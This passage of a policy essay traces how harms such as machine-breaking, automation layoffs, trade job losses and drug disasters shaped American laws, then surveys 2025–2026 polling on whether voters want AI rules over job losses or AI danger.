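That year the knitters' committee, led by a Nottingham lace worker named Gravener Henson, asked Parliament for a bill to regulate the hosiery and lace trades. The Commons passed a version of it, but the Lords rejected it in July.

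Birkland's theory explains the difference fairly well. The attacks were sudden, violent and confined to a few counties, and the victims were manufacturers whom ministers would listen to. The knitters' falling pay had none of these features. The triggering harm, meaning the harm that brings a problem to legislators' attention and that they cite as the reason for a law, was therefore the damage to the machines. Legislators heard about the loss of livelihood behind the attacks but passed no law to address it.

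The Act probably achieved little, even on its own terms. The authorities hanged some 60 to 70 alleged Luddites, 17 of them at York in January 1813, but judges seem to have sentenced them under older laws. The death penalty for frame-breaking lapsed in 1814, and Parliament restored it in 1817, when the movement had largely died down.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Unemployment in the United States rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and many people blamed automation. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) recounts that one business expert told *TIME* magazine automation was the country's second most important problem, after peace. But the country had also just been through a ten-month recession, and *TIME* admitted that nobody had worked out how many jobs were lost to machines and how many to the recession.

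Some of the losses were still severe. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, which devastated towns in Appalachia that had no other industry. The workers most at risk in mining, steel, car-making and the docks belonged to large unions, and the union federation, the AFL-CIO, had close ties to President Kennedy, a Democrat elected in 1960.

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962 to help displaced workers such as machinists. The federal government paid for courses and gave trainees an allowance while they attended. Unemployment among experienced workers fell soon after the Act passed, and officials turned the programme largely towards poor and young people who had never had a steady job. Roughly two million people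 enrolled before Congress replaced the programme in 1973.

Orley Ashenfelter's *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings* (1978) compared the earnings of people who began classroom training in early 1964 with those of other workers over the following years. Training raised men's earnings by about $150 to $500 a year at first, and perhaps half of that gain remained after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, and their gain did not fade. These gains were useful at 1960s wages but too small to make up for losing a well-paid union job.

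Congress returned to the subject in 1964 with *Public Law 88-444*, which created a national commission on technology and automation. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, the economist Robert Solow, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them.

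In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress accepted that technical change had sped up. Output per hour of work had grown by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 per cent a year since. But the commission blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on an economy that had grown too slowly to absorb both the extra productivity and a growing labour force. In its view, technology did much to determine which workers lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many were out of work and for how long. As evidence, it noted that unemployment had fallen from 5.4 per cent to about 4 per cent after the tax cut of 1964, while automation continued.

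Its recommendations went a long way beyond retraining:

- public jobs for people whom no private employer would hire, with the government as employer of last resort;
- a minimum income for every family;
- free public education for 14 years;
- a national computer system to match workers with vacancies;
- permanent help for families who wanted to leave declining areas.

None of these would have slowed automation. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement". The union members thought the report understated the pace of change, but they too proposed no limits on machines and asked instead for national economic planning. The commission wanted polluters to bear the costs of dirty air, but it never proposed that employers who automated should bear the full cost of the jobs they cut. At most,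 it suggested tax incentives for firms that helped their workers adjust.

Politicians shelved the proposals "amid economic shifts and political caution", according to Bunk, a history website. By the month the report came out, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent and the administration had begun to worry about inflation. The minimum income proposal lasted longest. A later presidential commission proposed it again, as Remapping Debate describes, and the House passed a modest version in 1970, but the Senate never approved it. The 1962 training law had passed within a year of the peak in unemployment, while the far more ambitious plan arrived after the fear had gone, when Kingdon would say there was no longer a problem stream to support it.

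### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the longest American experiment in helping displaced workers, gave extra benefits and training to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It is the best available guide to how a law compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI might work, because it ran for sixty years and economists have studied it closely.

The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union. As a member of a commission on foreign economic policy in 1953, he argued that the government had a particular duty to workers who lost their jobs because it had lowered a tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*. The commission rejected his proposal, objecting that many other economic changes also put people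 out of work, and critics have raised the same objection to the programme ever since. Senator John F. Kennedy introduced a bill based on McDonald's proposal in 1954, but it did not pass.

Eight years later, as president, Kennedy wanted wide powers to cut tariffs and needed the unions' support. Congress combined those powers with adjustment assistance in the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, told senators that the assistance was "indispensable to our support of the trade program as a whole". TAA was thus a concession that supporters of free trade made to get the votes they needed.

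**Eligibility.** Under the 1962 Act, three or more workers, their representative or their employer had to petition the Tariff Commission, a federal body that studied imports. The commission then had to find that a trade concession was the main reason imports had risen, and that they were causing or threatening substantial unemployment at the firm. Almost no group could prove both. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), the commission approved no petition until 1969, and only about 54,000 workers had qualified by 1975. By then Meany called the programme "burial insurance", and the AFL-CIO was backing a bill to restrict imports directly.

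The Trade Act of 1974 expanded aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers no longer had to link their layoffs to trade concessions and had to show only that imports had "contributed importantly" to them. The Labor Department took over deciding who qualified, and benefits rose to 70 per cent of a worker's former wage, up to a cap. More than 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981, half of them in 1980, when Japanese cars were taking sales from American carmakers. The annual cost reached $1.6 billion.

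The programme paid workers late and mostly in cash. Workers waited an average of 14 to 16 months for their first payment, and by then between half and 70 per cent of recipients had returned to work, often at the same plant. Only 4 per cent of those who qualified entered training. Of the $3.9 billion spent in seven years, $43 million paid for training, relocation and job searches outside the worker's local area. The budget office had refused to set up the trust fund that Congress had authorised for the programme, so more than four-fifths of trainees in 1980 and 1981 paid their own fees. The Office of Technology Assessment also notes that workers had good reason to wait for their old jobs, which usually paid better than any job they could get through training.

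**Cuts and extensions.** Congress cut Trade Adjustment Assistance benefits and tightened eligibility in 1981, and in 1988 it made training a condition of receiving cash. *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers* (Guth and Lee, 2017) reports that Congress later extended the programme to workers hurt by the North American trade agreement, workers at suppliers of affected firms and, in 2009, service workers. It also added a health insurance credit. By Guth and Lee's count, the programme had covered more than five million workers. In its last full form, it could support a worker in training for up to 130 weeks, including weeks on ordinary unemployment benefit. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

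Congress last renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 2015, together with a bill giving the president authority to negotiate trade deals. The renewal included a termination date, and since 1 July 2022 the Labor Department has been unable to accept new groups of workers. The House passed extensions in November 2021 and February 2022, but neither became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed, according to USW's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). The department still says on its website that it may not accept petitions "until further notice".

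The timing of the lapse fits TAA's origin as a way to win unions' consent to trade deals. Congress had usually renewed the programme alongside a trade bill, and by 2022 neither party was pushing for major new trade agreements, although workers were still losing jobs to imports.

TAA never covered people who lost their jobs to machines. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment asked whether a worker displaced by imports needed more help than a neighbour displaced by automation, and no one has found a convincing reason to think so. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending TAA to jobs lost to technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations. Workers on the list would not have to prove why their employer made cuts, which is where the 1962 law failed, but every trade would have a reason to lobby for a place on it. Senator Wyden's 2026 bill would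 avoid this difficulty by lengthening benefits when unemployment is high, whatever the cause.

### Did the assistance work?

The two most informative evaluations reach nearly opposite results. Dolfin and Schochet (2012) wrote *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* at the research firm Mathematica, under a Labor Department contract. They compared TAA participants with other manufacturing workers who had claimed unemployment benefits in the same or similar areas, matched on characteristics recorded in the data.

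*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares the later earnings of workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict Labor Department investigators. The department assigned each petition to an investigator more or less by chance, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Two groups of workers with equally strong cases could therefore get different decisions, which makes the comparison close to an experiment.

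| | Dolfin and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Participants and matched benefit claimants | Petitioners with lenient and strict investigators |
| Workers | From firms certified in 2005–06 | About 300,000, over 20 years |
| Follow-up | Four years | Ten years |
| Effect on the worker | Net loss of $26,837 | About $50,000 more in total earnings |
| Effect on society | Net loss of $53,802 per participant | Not estimated in the same way |

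Part of the gap comes from timing. Trainees give up wages while they train, so a four-year follow-up covers most of those lost wages but little of the later gain in earnings. Dolfin and Schochet also point out that their trainees finished in the middle of a deep recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it began.

The choice of comparison group probably matters more. Laid-off workers who expect to find a job soon have little reason to enrol in a long course, so participants may have had worse job prospects than non-participants with similar records. When Dolfin and Schochet compared participants only with workers who had used up their unemployment benefit, the estimated loss to society fell by about half, to $27,494. They treat this as the most favourable estimate, because the offer of training may have led participants to stay on benefit longer.

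Hyman's design handles that problem better and provides stronger evidence on whether the help raised workers' earnings. But it measures the effect in borderline cases, where investigators might disagree, and is less informative about plants that any investigator would have approved. The gain in annual earnings had also disappeared by the tenth year. To find the net benefit to society, one must subtract the programme's cost from the $50,000 in extra earnings.

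In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen (2013) took the Mathematica result as proof that TAA was ineffective and costly. He also objected that it gave generous benefits to a small fraction of laid-off workers, which is true whichever study is right. But his claim about ineffectiveness and cost leaves out a benefit that Dolfin and Schochet considered potentially large. They calculated that TAA's benefits would exceed its costs if it made even a modest contribution to getting free-trade laws through Congress. On that view, the main achievement of the compensation was to allow the freer trade that caused the job losses.

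### The WARN Act

Plant closures in the early 1980s led to a different kind of rule, which required employers to give notice before closing a plant. Between 1979 and 1983, about 5.1 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because a plant closed or moved, an employer abolished the position, or work ran short. Unions had sought a law on plant closures since the 1970s, and the House narrowly defeated one in 1985. In 1988 Democrats put a notice requirement into a large trade bill, which President Reagan vetoed, citing the requirement as one of his reasons. Congress then passed the requirement separately. It was an election year and the measure was popular, so Reagan let it become law without his signature.

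The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice before closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs, or before a mass layoff. A layoff counts as "mass" if it affects at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 who make up a third of the workforce there. The notice goes to the workers or their union, to the state and to the local government. An employer can give shorter notice after a natural disaster or an unforeseeable business setback, and a failing company can do so while it seeks money to keep a plant open.

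An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. No federal agency enforces this, so workers have to sue. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that employers had given notice in only about a third of the closures and layoffs that appeared to require it.

Like a preventive rule, WARN applies before the harm, but it only ensures that workers know a layoff is coming. An employer may replace its whole staff with software if it gives them two months' notice. The Act does not require employers to explain the layoff, though some states have begun asking them to report whether AI or automation played a part. That makes the notices more useful as data on layoffs than as protection for workers. The Act does not cover layoffs spread over many small offices, or jobs cut by not replacing people who leave.

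### Limits on the machines themselves

New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949. The Retail Gasoline Dispensing Safety Act allows only trained attendants to fill a customer's tank. The state cites fire safety, since attendants can make sure that drivers turn off their engines and put out their cigarettes. The usual account of the law's origin, however, is that station owners went to the legislature after a dealer in Hackensack opened a large self-service station and undercut them by a few cents a gallon.

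The ban has kept attendants in work for more than seventy-five years. Philosophers writing about AI have noted it, along with the Luddites. But it is poor evidence that displaced workers can stop a technology, because business owners sought the ban to protect their prices, and the attendants benefited as a side effect. The ban also stayed in force after the safety argument for it had weakened, since drivers in other states have pumped their own gas for decades with few fires. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951 and largely repealed it in 2023.

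Railway unions also used safety to argue for laws that protected jobs. From the early twentieth century they persuaded several states to set a minimum crew for trains, on the ground that small crews were dangerous. When diesel engines replaced steam, firemen no longer had fires to tend. The railways wanted to drop the position, and the unions threatened a national strike. In 1963 Congress prevented the strike by sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration instead of deciding it itself. The arbitrators let the railways phase out most firemen's jobs on freight and yard trains.

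Dockworkers have done better by bargaining. In 1960 the Pacific coast longshore union, led by Harry Bridges, signed a Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the port employers. Bridges thought machines were coming whatever his members did, so he negotiated terms for accepting them. The employers could bring in new equipment and drop old work rules. In return they paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered men. Cargo then grew so fast that the union never had to use the earnings guarantee.

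The union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts took a harder line. About 45,000 of its members struck for three days in October 2024, with automation as one of the main issues. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 kept an existing ban on fully automated equipment and tied new semi-automated machinery to staffing guarantees. These limits were set without legislation and are among the strictest on labour-saving technology in the United States.

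These private agreements bind only the employers who signed them and protect only the union's members, not warehouse clerks or lorry drivers further down the supply chain. They also depended on dockworkers' unusual bargaining power, since a few tens of thousands of them can stop much of a country's trade within a day and employers cannot easily move a harbour. Office workers lack this power because their employers can quickly move the work to another city or country.

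### Why legislators restrict imports more readily than machines

None of the national laws on job loss described so far limited a labour-saving technology. The 1812 Act protected the machines. The laws of 1962 and 1974 paid for training and benefits, the 1964 law paid for a study, and the 1988 law required written notice of layoffs. Legislation restricting a technology came from the states, and its sponsors justified it on safety grounds.

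Legislators have been much less reluctant to restrict the cause of job losses when it was foreign. Before TAA existed, an "escape clause" allowed the government to restore a tariff if imports hurt an American industry. Layoffs of car workers in 1980 led to record spending on TAA, and in 1981 the Reagan administration also pressed Japan into limiting its car exports. Legislators probably treat imports and machines differently because a quota first hurts foreign companies, which have no votes in Congress, although consumers pay for it later. A limit on machines hurts domestic employers, who lobby hard against it and can warn that competitors abroad will automate anyway. In Wilson's terms, both measures have concentrated beneficiaries, but only the limit on machines has concentrated opponents at home.

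AI laws could target domestic companies or foreign ones. The leading American developers have a lot of money to spend on politics. Chinese models would be an easier target, and lawmakers could present a law against them as protecting jobs, security or both.

A second explanation is that the alarm never lasted long enough. Unemployment in the 1960s peaked at about 7 per cent and then fell, so Congress never had to decide what to do if retraining failed. The Great Depression is the closest thing to a test of what it would have done. In 1933, with about a quarter of the labour force out of work, Congress let industries write binding codes of conduct under the National Industrial Recovery Act. The code for cotton textiles barred mills from running their machinery for more than two 40-hour shifts a week, and dozens of other codes restricted new machinery or plant. Mill owners wanted these limits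 mainly to stop overproduction from driving down prices, but the law also openly aimed to spread the available work. The Supreme Court struck down the law in May 1935, less than two years after the first code took effect.

This episode suggests that moderate and mass unemployment may lead to different kinds of law, and that forecasts about AI based on the 1960s or on TAA apply only to moderate unemployment. But it is a single case under an unusual statute, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

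## Does the harm that prompts a law decide what the law contains?

The laws that followed accidents look very different from those that followed job losses. The table compares seven American examples.

| Law | Who must comply | Preventive or compensatory | Who holds the power | Who pays | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York factory code, 1912–14 | Factory owners | Preventive | State labour department | Employers | Where factories are and what inspectors find |
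| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Airlines, pilots, aircraft makers | Preventive | Federal Aviation Agency | Airlines and taxpayers | Who flies, in what and where |
| Coal Act, 1969 | Mine operators | Both | Interior Department, for safety | Operators for safety; at first, taxpayers for benefits | Inspection results and dust levels |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Tanker owners and oil companies | Both | Mainly the Coast Guard | Spillers, then a fund fed by an oil tax | Plans for dealing with spills |
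| Manpower Act, 1962 | Nobody outside the programme | Compensatory | Mainly the Labor Department | Taxpayers | Trends in jobs and skills |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 and 1974 | Nobody outside the programme | Compensatory | Tariff Commission, then Labor Department | Taxpayers | Whether imports cost a firm's workers their jobs |
| WARN Act, 1988 | Larger employers | Neither; requires notice | No agency; workers sue | Employers | When and where layoffs will happen |

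Each accident law requires a particular industry to take precautions and lets officials check that it does. The job-loss laws mostly put no duties on employers, and taxpayers cover the cost. They also give the government much less information about what happens inside companies. For example, a mine inspector can measure the dust underground, but employers don't have to say in a WARN notice whether software replaced the workers.

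Most of the exceptions are laws prompted by accidents. The Coal Act and the Oil Pollution Act both prevent and compensate, while none of the three job-loss laws prevents a layoff. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 shows that a slow harm can lead to a preventive law without a single dramatic accident. The responses to job loss that are closest to prevention are the short-lived industrial codes of 1933, some of which limited the hours machines could run.

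The pattern may exist because a mine explosion is a loss to the owner as well as to the miners, whereas a layoff usually saves the employer money. Legislators can try to prevent explosions without giving up anything people want from a mine, but they can't prevent automation without giving up something people want from it.

The comparison is also partly circular. Historians call the Coal Act a response to Farmington, but the miners who went on strike that spring were demanding action on black lung. If people pick the triggering harm partly because it matches the law, the match is poor evidence that the harm caused the law.

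### How a harm could shape the text

A harm influences a law partly through the way people define the problem. Kingdon distinguished conditions, which officials put up with, from problems, which they think they should do something about. Mazarr, in *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting*, adds that a "causal story" helps turn a harm into a public issue by explaining what caused the suffering and who is to blame. It is easier to tell a short, convincing story about harm caused by a locked factory door than about the decline of an occupation, which seldom has so clear a culprit.

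Defining a problem can also remove a subject from discussion before anyone drafts a bill. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts to help the state develop guardrails for generative AI. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cited a survey in which Californians worried about jobs, among other things, but left out AI's effects on work because they understood the governor's request to be mainly about frontier models. They recommended whistleblower protection, outside testing and incident reporting, all of which suit a safety problem.

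The definition then helps determine which committee gets the bill. In Congress, the committees that write tax law also handle trade and unemployment insurance, so a bill about displaced workers often goes to members who usually work with taxes and benefits. Commerce committees oversee regulators and are used to writing rules for industries. Each committee also has its own staff, regular witnesses and lobbyists.

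When a crisis comes, safety engineers tend to have a draft standard ready, while labour economists tend to have a training scheme. The demands also depend on who mobilises. After the Farmington mine disaster, widows and miners went to Washington to demand safer mines. A union whose members are losing work has good reason to ask for income first.

These influences are hard to separate when a harm comes before any bill. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 are a better test because Congress was already considering a bill when each disaster happened.

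### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. They quote the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's version, in which a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public protests, and elected officials respond with regulation. This "tragedy narrative" is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. The critical events Carpenter and Sin list include a novel about meatpacking, a gas leak and an epidemic of birth defects. The narrative offers a reason for officials to regulate, but little indication of what their regulations will contain.

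The bill that became the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 began in the Department of Agriculture in the spring of 1933. Under the existing law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not stop the sale of a lethal drug if the drug met its own standard of strength and carried no false label. David Cavers, a law professor who helped write the bill, was told to keep the FDA as a policing body that acted after a violation. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers says a licensing system would have protected consumers much better, if feasible, but that Congress would never have accepted one.

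The chairmen of both agriculture committees said they could not consider the bill. It went to Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor on the Commerce Committee, who introduced it in June 1933 without reading all of it. Lobbyists then spent years changing it. Publishers, who feared losing income from brand advertising, got quality grades for food removed from the bill. Makers of patent medicines won a Senate vote, 44 to 29, to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once. Soap makers obtained an exemption from the rules on cosmetics. The bill failed in 1936 when the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA any power over advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had lobbied hard to keep that power for itself.

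In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and the company had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats, according to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

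Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed the 1933 bill. That bill would have made it easier to seize the medicine, but would not have required anyone to test a drug before selling it. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore wrote new bills, and Congress added Chapman's to the main one. A company now had to send the government its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods before it sold a new drug. It could start selling after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture objected or asked for more time. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, a medical history of the episode, describes how this changed the FDA from an agency that confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones.

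The deaths therefore changed the law's content by adding the kind of advance check that its drafters had thought they could not get. Copeland's version passed the Senate without debate. But the deaths did not help the bill's supporters on other provisions. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left drug advertising with the FTC. In June the House sided with apple growers, who wanted more power to challenge federal rules in court because they feared strict limits on pesticide residues. House and Senate negotiators later softened the House's clause.

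The deaths' role in the bill's passage is less clear. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, credits the public outcry with getting the bill through Congress, and FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, from a food and drug law institute, also says the crisis pushed it into law. But the Senate had passed a version in March 1937, six months before the first deaths, and the House had passed one the year before. Cavers, who admitted he was a biased judge, wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. In this case, the disaster's effect on the law's content is easier to show than its effect on the timing, the reverse of what Kingdon's theory would suggest.

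### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next major drug law began as a campaign about prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, spent three years investigating the drug industry. His bill was meant to lower prices by increasing competition, but it could not win enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. Kefauver had also proposed requiring companies to prove through controlled trials that their drugs worked.

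Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had fought to keep it off the American market. Morton Mintz, who wrote the *Washington Post* story about her, recalls in Nieman Reports that the paper learned about her from one of Kefauver's aides. Kefauver's office thus helped create the public alarm that rescued his bill. A triggering harm is hard to separate from organised advocates when the advocates have brought it to the public's attention.

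Both houses passed the amendments unanimously in October 1962. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the shock over thalidomide, rather than Kefauver's long investigation, with getting the law passed. But the shock did not save his main proposal, a provision to lower prices. The headline of *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* reported that the Senate voted down that provision when it approved its version, which gave the government authority to require tests on animals.

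The final law combined old and new provisions. The requirement to prove that a drug worked came from Kefauver's earlier proposals and had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The tighter rules on experimental drugs matched the harm more closely. Before 1962, companies could freely send such drugs to qualified investigators if they labelled them as experimental, and American patients had received thalidomide this way.

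Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and have since caused deaths by reducing the number of useful new drugs. They are right that proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, and the 1938 Act had already kept it from general sale. Their argument is weaker against the controls on experimental drugs. Whether the amendments have caused more deaths than they prevented is a separate question that depends on how many useful drugs they delayed and how many useless or dangerous ones they kept out.

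*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, calls the drug rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. But thalidomide does cause them in rabbits, and Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the Elixir was lethal. "Panic" also poorly describes the effectiveness rule, which Kefauver had proposed before the public alarm.

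### Do drafts matter more than disasters?

The rival view is that a crisis determines when a law passes, but the law's content comes from earlier drafting and organised advocates. The economist Milton Friedman wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. Herder (2023) makes a related point about drug law in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warning that attention to one notorious drug can hide the longer history of the institution that regulates it.

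Most of the 1938 Act fits this view, since its rules on food, labels and cosmetics came out of years of bargaining. So does the 1962 rule on effectiveness. But Congress also added provisions to each law to address the disaster that prompted it. And most of Kefauver's provisions to increase price competition failed, even though he had already drafted them.

The better explanation is that a disaster makes certain provisions hard to oppose. After the Elixir deaths, few members of Congress wanted to argue against testing new drugs, but they could still side with the FTC or the apple growers without appearing to oppose drug safety. In 1962 Kefauver's supporters could present proof of effectiveness as part of making medicines safe, but they could not present lower prices that way. A provision is easier to pass if voters can see it as an answer to the harm, even if it is not a logical one.

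### The Iraq war

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a more extreme example of people applying an old plan to a new crisis. During the 1990s a group of mostly Republican foreign policy specialists campaigned to remove Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, from power. In 1998 they urged President Clinton to make this a priority, and Congress authorised $97 million in military aid for Iraqi opposition groups. Several members of the group, including Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, took senior posts under President George W. Bush in 2001. According to Mazarr, the new administration discussed ways to pressure Saddam but had no plan to invade.

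Wolfowitz was pressing for action against Iraq within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, although a White House counterterrorism official had told Bush that there was no evidence of Iraqi support for al-Qaeda, the group responsible. Mazarr argues that policy advocates normally behave this way, looking for problems to which they can attach a favourite solution. The historian Steven Hurst, quoted by History News Network, calls the attacks mainly a "facilitator of existing desires".

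But the attacks also changed the plan. The group had spent years preparing for Iraqi rebels to overthrow Saddam with American help, after which Iraqis would run the country. The United States instead sent its own army, but officials still assumed that the aftermath would largely take care of itself. Mazarr thinks this helps to explain why they planned so badly for the occupation. Supporters of a ready-made law could also keep assumptions that no longer fit if a crisis let them expand it well beyond its original purpose.

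Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, applies the case to AI in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*. He suggests that a disaster caused by people misusing AI could empower those who are mainly worried about AI systems taking control, even though the two dangers are different. He also warns that this group might choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. However, a crisis does not remove every earlier constraint. One reader of the essay commented that nobody had a plan ready for invading Saudi Arabia, the home of 15 of the 19 hijackers, because the American economy depended on its oil.

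Historians still disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), by Joseph Stieb, divides them into a security school, which emphasises fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which emphasises the wish to preserve and extend American power. If the security school is right, fear of another attack drove the invasion, so it was more closely connected to the attacks than the analogy assumes.

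The war is also an imperfect guide to legislation. The advocates of removing Saddam already held high office, and Congress only had to authorise the use of force. A regulatory statute has many separate clauses for lobbyists to fight over, and AI companies have far more influence in Congress than Saddam did. The analogy therefore fits a president's emergency orders better than a law on frontier AI.

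The drug laws are the better evidence about statutes, and they suggest that the triggering harm strongly influences a few provisions, while drafters and lobbyists decide most of the text. Job loss is less helpful to supporters of preventive rules, because the most direct way to prevent it is to limit the machine, which employers oppose as strongly after a layoff as before. A bill about jobs could still become a law about safety, much as Kefauver's bill about prices did, but his became one only after a second harm, which his own staff had helped to publicise.

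## Do voters want AI rules because of jobs or because of danger?

Most American voters want AI rules because of both job losses and danger, and neither reason is clearly ahead in the polls. But few based their vote on either fear in the November 2026 midterms. Voters acted most decisively against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and their main complaints were about electricity bills, water and land.

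Polls on AI measure three things that are easy to confuse: how much people worry, whether they would support rules, and whether the issue affects their vote. Many people worry about AI and support rules on it but vote based on other issues, such as the price of groceries. The harm they have in mind affects which provisions are hard to oppose, as it did with the drug laws.

### Worry and support for rules

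In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters said they were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. That figure includes both people who fear losing their jobs and people who fear AI itself.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults about both jobs and danger on 24–28 September 2026. The survey had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial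 intelligence is developing too fast*).

People distinguished between the items on the list. Only about half thought promoting innovation was that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. But nobody had to choose between workers and human control, so the tie doesn't show which one people would give up. "Human control" is also vague. Some people may have pictured a runaway model, and others an official who checks a computer's decisions.

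Polls that focus on one of the two fears find similar levels of support for action on AI. In May, 80 per cent of Americans wanted AI workforce programmes (Kornbluh and Rodney, *Milken-Harris Poll*, 2026). In June, 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The six-point gap means little, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. Both policies are also easy to support when nobody mentions what they cost. Support may be lower for stopping the technology itself. Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

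Voters are not yet sharply divided by party on whether AI needs rules. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither. If a serious AI accident happened now, the public would therefore start out less divided than it was over nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

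### What happens when people hear that AI threatens jobs?

Ordinary polls can't show whether job losses would increase support for AI laws, because people who fear for their jobs may differ from other people in many ways. Three survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment that divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would take their own job and other people's, and said how much they worried and which policies they favoured.

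Shorter timelines generally did not increase people's worry, nor did they increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more worry than in the control group but the same views on policy. Only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry by itself. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that readers may have found the later date more believable. In early 2024, many people probably thought it far-fetched that AI could replace nurses within two years.

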